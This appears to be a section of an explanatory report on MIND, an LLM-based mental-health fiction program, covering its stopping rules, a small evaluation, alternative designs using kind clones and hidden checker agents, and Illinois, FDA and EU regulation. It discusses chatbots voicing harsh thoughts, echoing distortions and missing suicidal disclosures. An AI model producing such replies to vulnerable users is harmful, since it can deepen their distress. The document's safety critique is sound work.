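MIND's student experiment excluded people who were ill, and researchers testing similar software often do the same. In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three questionnaires to exclude anyone with severe social anxiety, depression or general anxiety.

Shirvani screened 1,300 people and found 271 eligible, about one in five. She excluded people who had suicidal thoughts, had severe problems they struggled to cope with, or had recently changed their medication or treatment. But she also excluded people who had no mental-health concerns or strongly opposed using AI for mental health, so the figures don't show how many people would have been at risk. They do suggest that a product for people who want help with their problems and are well enough to use it may suit fewer people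 than its developers hope.

The results of an initial screening also go out of date. A student who passes a questionnaire in September may be depressed by January, so a program for repeated use would have to repeat the screening.

Besides health, screening could check whether users are kinder to friends than to themselves. Burns's role-play with a friend works only for patients with this double standard, and the same may be true of MIND. A developer could ask new users what they would say to a friend who had failed an exam. Someone with nothing kind to say is unlikely to gain much from comforting MIND's character, however healthy they are. The question would be easy to add, but researchers would first have to find out whether the answers predict who benefits.

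### MIND's stopping rules

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the program itself more careful. They worried that conversations might get stuck, so they wrote a second version of the prompt for the strategist, the agent that plans the story. This version instructs the model to end the dialogue in four situations:

- **Stagnation:** the user repeats the same distortion over several rounds and shows no sign of change.
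- **Suicidal thoughts:** the user reveals them, even indirectly.
- **Emotional outbursts:** the user suddenly shows extreme anger, sadness or anxiety.
- **Worsening distortion:** the scenes seem to be reinforcing the user's distortions and making symptoms worse.

A therapist would watch for the same things, but the strategist receives only the story and the user's comforting words, and a user who is crying may still type "you'll be fine". The strategist runs at the end of each round, after the user has read the devil's speech, so it can only prevent the next scene. If the user is too upset to reply, it may not run at all.

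When a user reveals suicidal thoughts, the prompt instructs the model to stop generating the story immediately. A more worrying problem is that it doesn't instruct the model to ask whether the user is safe, give a crisis line number or alert a supervisor. Someone who has just typed that living is too painful might see only that the story has ended.

The strategist's answer has a yes-or-no field for whether the story is over. The model enters "yes" both in an emergency and when the character has recovered, so the rest of the software couldn't distinguish the two without interpreting the model's written explanation. A separate field for emergencies, connected to a message and a human contact, would be a simple improvement.

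The stagnation rule has a different problem. According to the same prompt, the comforter's advice will probably fail to change the character's distortion, and the character may not respond at all. The strategist is therefore instructed both to make progress unlikely and to end the session if there is none. The rule is about the user's distortion and the other instruction is about the character's, but the prompt refers to a user, a patient and a protagonist, and a model could easily confuse them. If the session ends for lack of progress, a user who feels hopeless might take that as confirmation.

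The rule also lets the model change the subject and continue, although the instruction introducing the list is to end the dialogue. As the basis for the rules, Chen and colleagues cite a study of personality traits associated with suicidal behaviour in depressed patients. Such a study might help identify who is at risk, but it is an odd source for rules about when to end a conversation.

### The test on 70 samples

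Chen and colleagues compared the strategist with and without these rules on 70 generated samples, ten for each of seven themes. They counted a sample as a failure if the user's thoughts had not fully shifted within ten rounds. The failure rate was 9 per cent without the rules and 6 per cent with them. If they ran each version 70 times, that is about six failures compared with four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call the improvement minimal.

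Even a large improvement would not have shown that the rules prevent harm, and good stopping rules might raise the failure rate. Suppose a user writes in the third round that there is no point in living, and the program correctly stops. The user's thoughts have not shifted, so by this definition the session is a failure. If the program ignored the remark and steered the story to a cheerful ending, the session could count as a success.

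The samples probably rarely triggered the rules anyway. If a language model played the user, as it does when MIND runs automatically, it was unlikely to generate talk of suicide or an angry outburst. Chen and colleagues don't report how often any of the four rules ended a session.

A better test would use conversations written for the purpose. In some, the user's replies would become steadily darker, while in others the user would mention death harmlessly, for example when remembering a grandmother. Researchers could then count the emergencies the program missed and the harmless conversations it stopped, and look at what the user would have seen next.

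### Designs that reduce the risk

Stopping rules take effect after trouble has begun. Other designs are meant to make trouble less likely, mostly by changing who voices the harsh thought or how harsh it can be.

| Design | Risk it addresses | People who have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The user voices the criticism and the software replies kindly | The software invents harsher criticism | 120 adults |
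| A copy of the user suggests other ways to see an event | The software agrees with the distortion | None; interviews only |
| Several inner voices talk and the user moderates | One distorted voice dominates | 17 young adults |
| A script describes a feared situation in everyday detail | The scene is too frightening | 19 young adults |
| A hidden agent checks the agent that talks to the user | The software gives poor or harmful replies | 61 adults |

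#### A kind voice

The self-clones in Shirvani's experiment reverse MIND's roles. Each clone spoke as a future version of the user who had already got through the present difficulty. One participant wrote that they sometimes felt like the most useless person in the world, but knew this wasn't true. The clone replied "Ha, exactly!", which was presumably meant for the second remark but could be read as agreeing with the first. A kind agent can still reply clumsily, but at least the harsh words here came from the user.

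The clones were more engaging than a generic counsellor only for the 64 of 120 users who found them believable. Across all 120, engagement was no higher than with the counsellor. The result for the 64 may overstate the clones' effect, because people willing to believe in a future self may be easier to engage. When 66 of the users returned ten weeks later, their engagement was about the same.

Some of the doubters were hard on themselves. "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person," one wrote about the wise future self. So the people who most need a kind voice may be the least likely to trust it. Supporters of MIND could fairly argue that such people need to find the kind words themselves, but the same people would probably find a devil agent very believable.

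#### A copy that offers alternatives

Shirvani and colleagues interviewed prospective users, who liked the idea of a self-clone that would challenge them in a friendly way and nudge them in the right direction, but feared it might become an "echo chamber of negative thoughts". One of the professionals recommended planning a way out of such loops in advance. Shirvani and colleagues want designers to provide a gentle way to end a session, in ordinary use as well as in emergencies.

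Too much optimism would also be a mistake, because a depressed user may feel that a cheerful clone hasn't understood them. This kind of clone would avoid the devil's main risk, but users would get less practice because the software would supply the answer.

#### Several voices

*InnerPond* gives the user more control than MIND does over what the voices say. Jeon and colleagues had a language model suggest about ten voices based on a survey, and eight of the 17 participants deleted one or two that didn't fit. One man added a voice that believed in him, to balance one that was anxious about being ordinary. MIND's users can't edit or delete the devil's thoughts, so a fear they don't have stays in the story.

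Some participants found it easier to examine a weakness when a separate voice expressed it, as supporters of externalisation would expect. Others found the exchange tiring. One woman said that a voice that is too negative is draining "even though it's me", and another's hesitant voice kept returning to the same points. According to Jeon and colleagues, a voice that never changes can trap the user in a loop, but one that gives in too easily is no longer worth arguing with. MIND's designers face the same dilemma.

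One participant at first rejected a voice that said he lacked expertise. After talking to it, he thought he might have had this anxiety all along without noticing. This may have been gradual acceptance, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, but someone who had picked up a new doubt from the software might say much the same. Two weeks later, many participants still found the exercise useful, but the study didn't measure how strongly they believed what the voices had said. Jeon and colleagues recommend extra safeguards for vulnerable users, such as session limits and human support, and clinical oversight for anyone in acute distress.

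#### Tolerable scripts

In imaginal exposure, a person repeatedly imagines a feared situation in detail so that it gradually becomes less frightening. Wang and colleagues designed a chatbot, ImaginalExpoBot, to help people with social anxiety do this at home. Users pick one of eight situations, such as a party or a job interview, and answer questions about the place, the people there, and what they themselves would see, hear and feel. After about 10 to 15 exchanges, the chatbot writes a script and turns it into a recording.

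Five mental-health professionals helped to design the program and recommended everyday details over catastrophic outcomes. In an example about a party, the listener's heart pounds slightly and the room is crowded, but nobody laughs at them or asks them to leave. MIND's devil is not limited to everyday details. One user said the program had helped them avoid catastrophising about meeting a new roommate.

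Wang and colleagues conclude that the scripts kept anxiety within a "window of tolerance", meaning uncomfortable but manageable. They base this on comments, including one professional's prediction that a recording might cause a small spike in anxiety. They didn't measure anxiety while people listened.

One user complained that the program had "regurgitated what I said to it". A script that repeats the user's own details may be dull, but it is unlikely to introduce a new fear. A therapist can also read a script before the client hears it, and Wang and colleagues recommend involving therapists in this way. This would be harder with MIND, which writes each new speech in response to the user's last message, but a therapist could still approve the opening speech.

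#### A hidden checker

Held, Pridgen and colleagues, in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, tested a program in which an AI therapist helps users question their beliefs. A hidden supervisor agent reads the conversation and advises the therapist on how to improve, and a hidden rater estimates how the user's belief is changing. The rater is the part most relevant to MIND, which doesn't track the user's belief.

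Sixty-one adults used Socrates 2.0 an average of 6.7 times over four weeks. Their symptoms of depression, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress fell by 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. The study had no control group, so some participants might have improved anyway. It didn't exclude anyone for being ill, but most participants had mild symptoms. Held and colleagues don't report the rater's estimates, so we don't know whether participants came to believe their negative thoughts less.

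Many users found the questions repetitive. Held and colleagues think the supervisor may have contributed to this, because it keeps the conversation on the belief the user first stated. One participant no longer needed the program because they could predict what it would ask. That is a good result when the program asks about evidence, but it would be a bad one if the user had memorised distortions voiced by an agent.

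MIND could use a hidden agent to read each of the devil's speeches before the user does and remove any fear the user hadn't mentioned. In the exam-failure case, this agent might have removed the line about not graduating. But it could miss the same problems as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model, so it would not replace testing with people.

### What the law allows

How the law treats a devil agent depends largely on what its seller claims it does. Chen and colleagues describe MIND both as interactive fiction and as "psychological healing", so it could be sold as either.

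The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, restricts who can offer therapy. It is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to a press release from the state's licensing department, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed professionals may use it for administrative and supplementary support.

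A company therefore could not sell a devil agent to the public in Illinois as therapy. A clinic that followed Chen and colleagues' advice about supervision could still break the law, because the Act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, and MIND's guide and devil both address the user directly.

A game would have a better chance of being allowed under the Illinois Act. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) notes that the Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A game about a stressed lawyer could probably use the self-help exemption, but one that promised psychological healing might not. The guide could cause more legal trouble than the devil because the guide's prompt casts it as a professional counsellor who follows a therapeutic method.

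In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law defines a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A devil agent sold as a treatment for depression would meet this definition, and its maker would normally need the FDA's permission to market it. The definition would not cover a game that made no health claims.

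A seller might also make a claim between the two, such as that the program helps people manage everyday stress. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk products for general wellness. But a program that voices hopeless thoughts to someone who may be depressed is not obviously low-risk, so the seller couldn't safely assume that this policy would apply.

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, including in advertising. Software intended to treat or alleviate a disease is a medical device and needs a clinical evaluation before it goes on sale. Software intended for general well-being is not a medical device, so a devil agent sold as a game would normally avoid these requirements.

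The EU's AI Act applies to games as well. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover a devil agent designed to keep depressed people playing, but probably not one that upset a few users.
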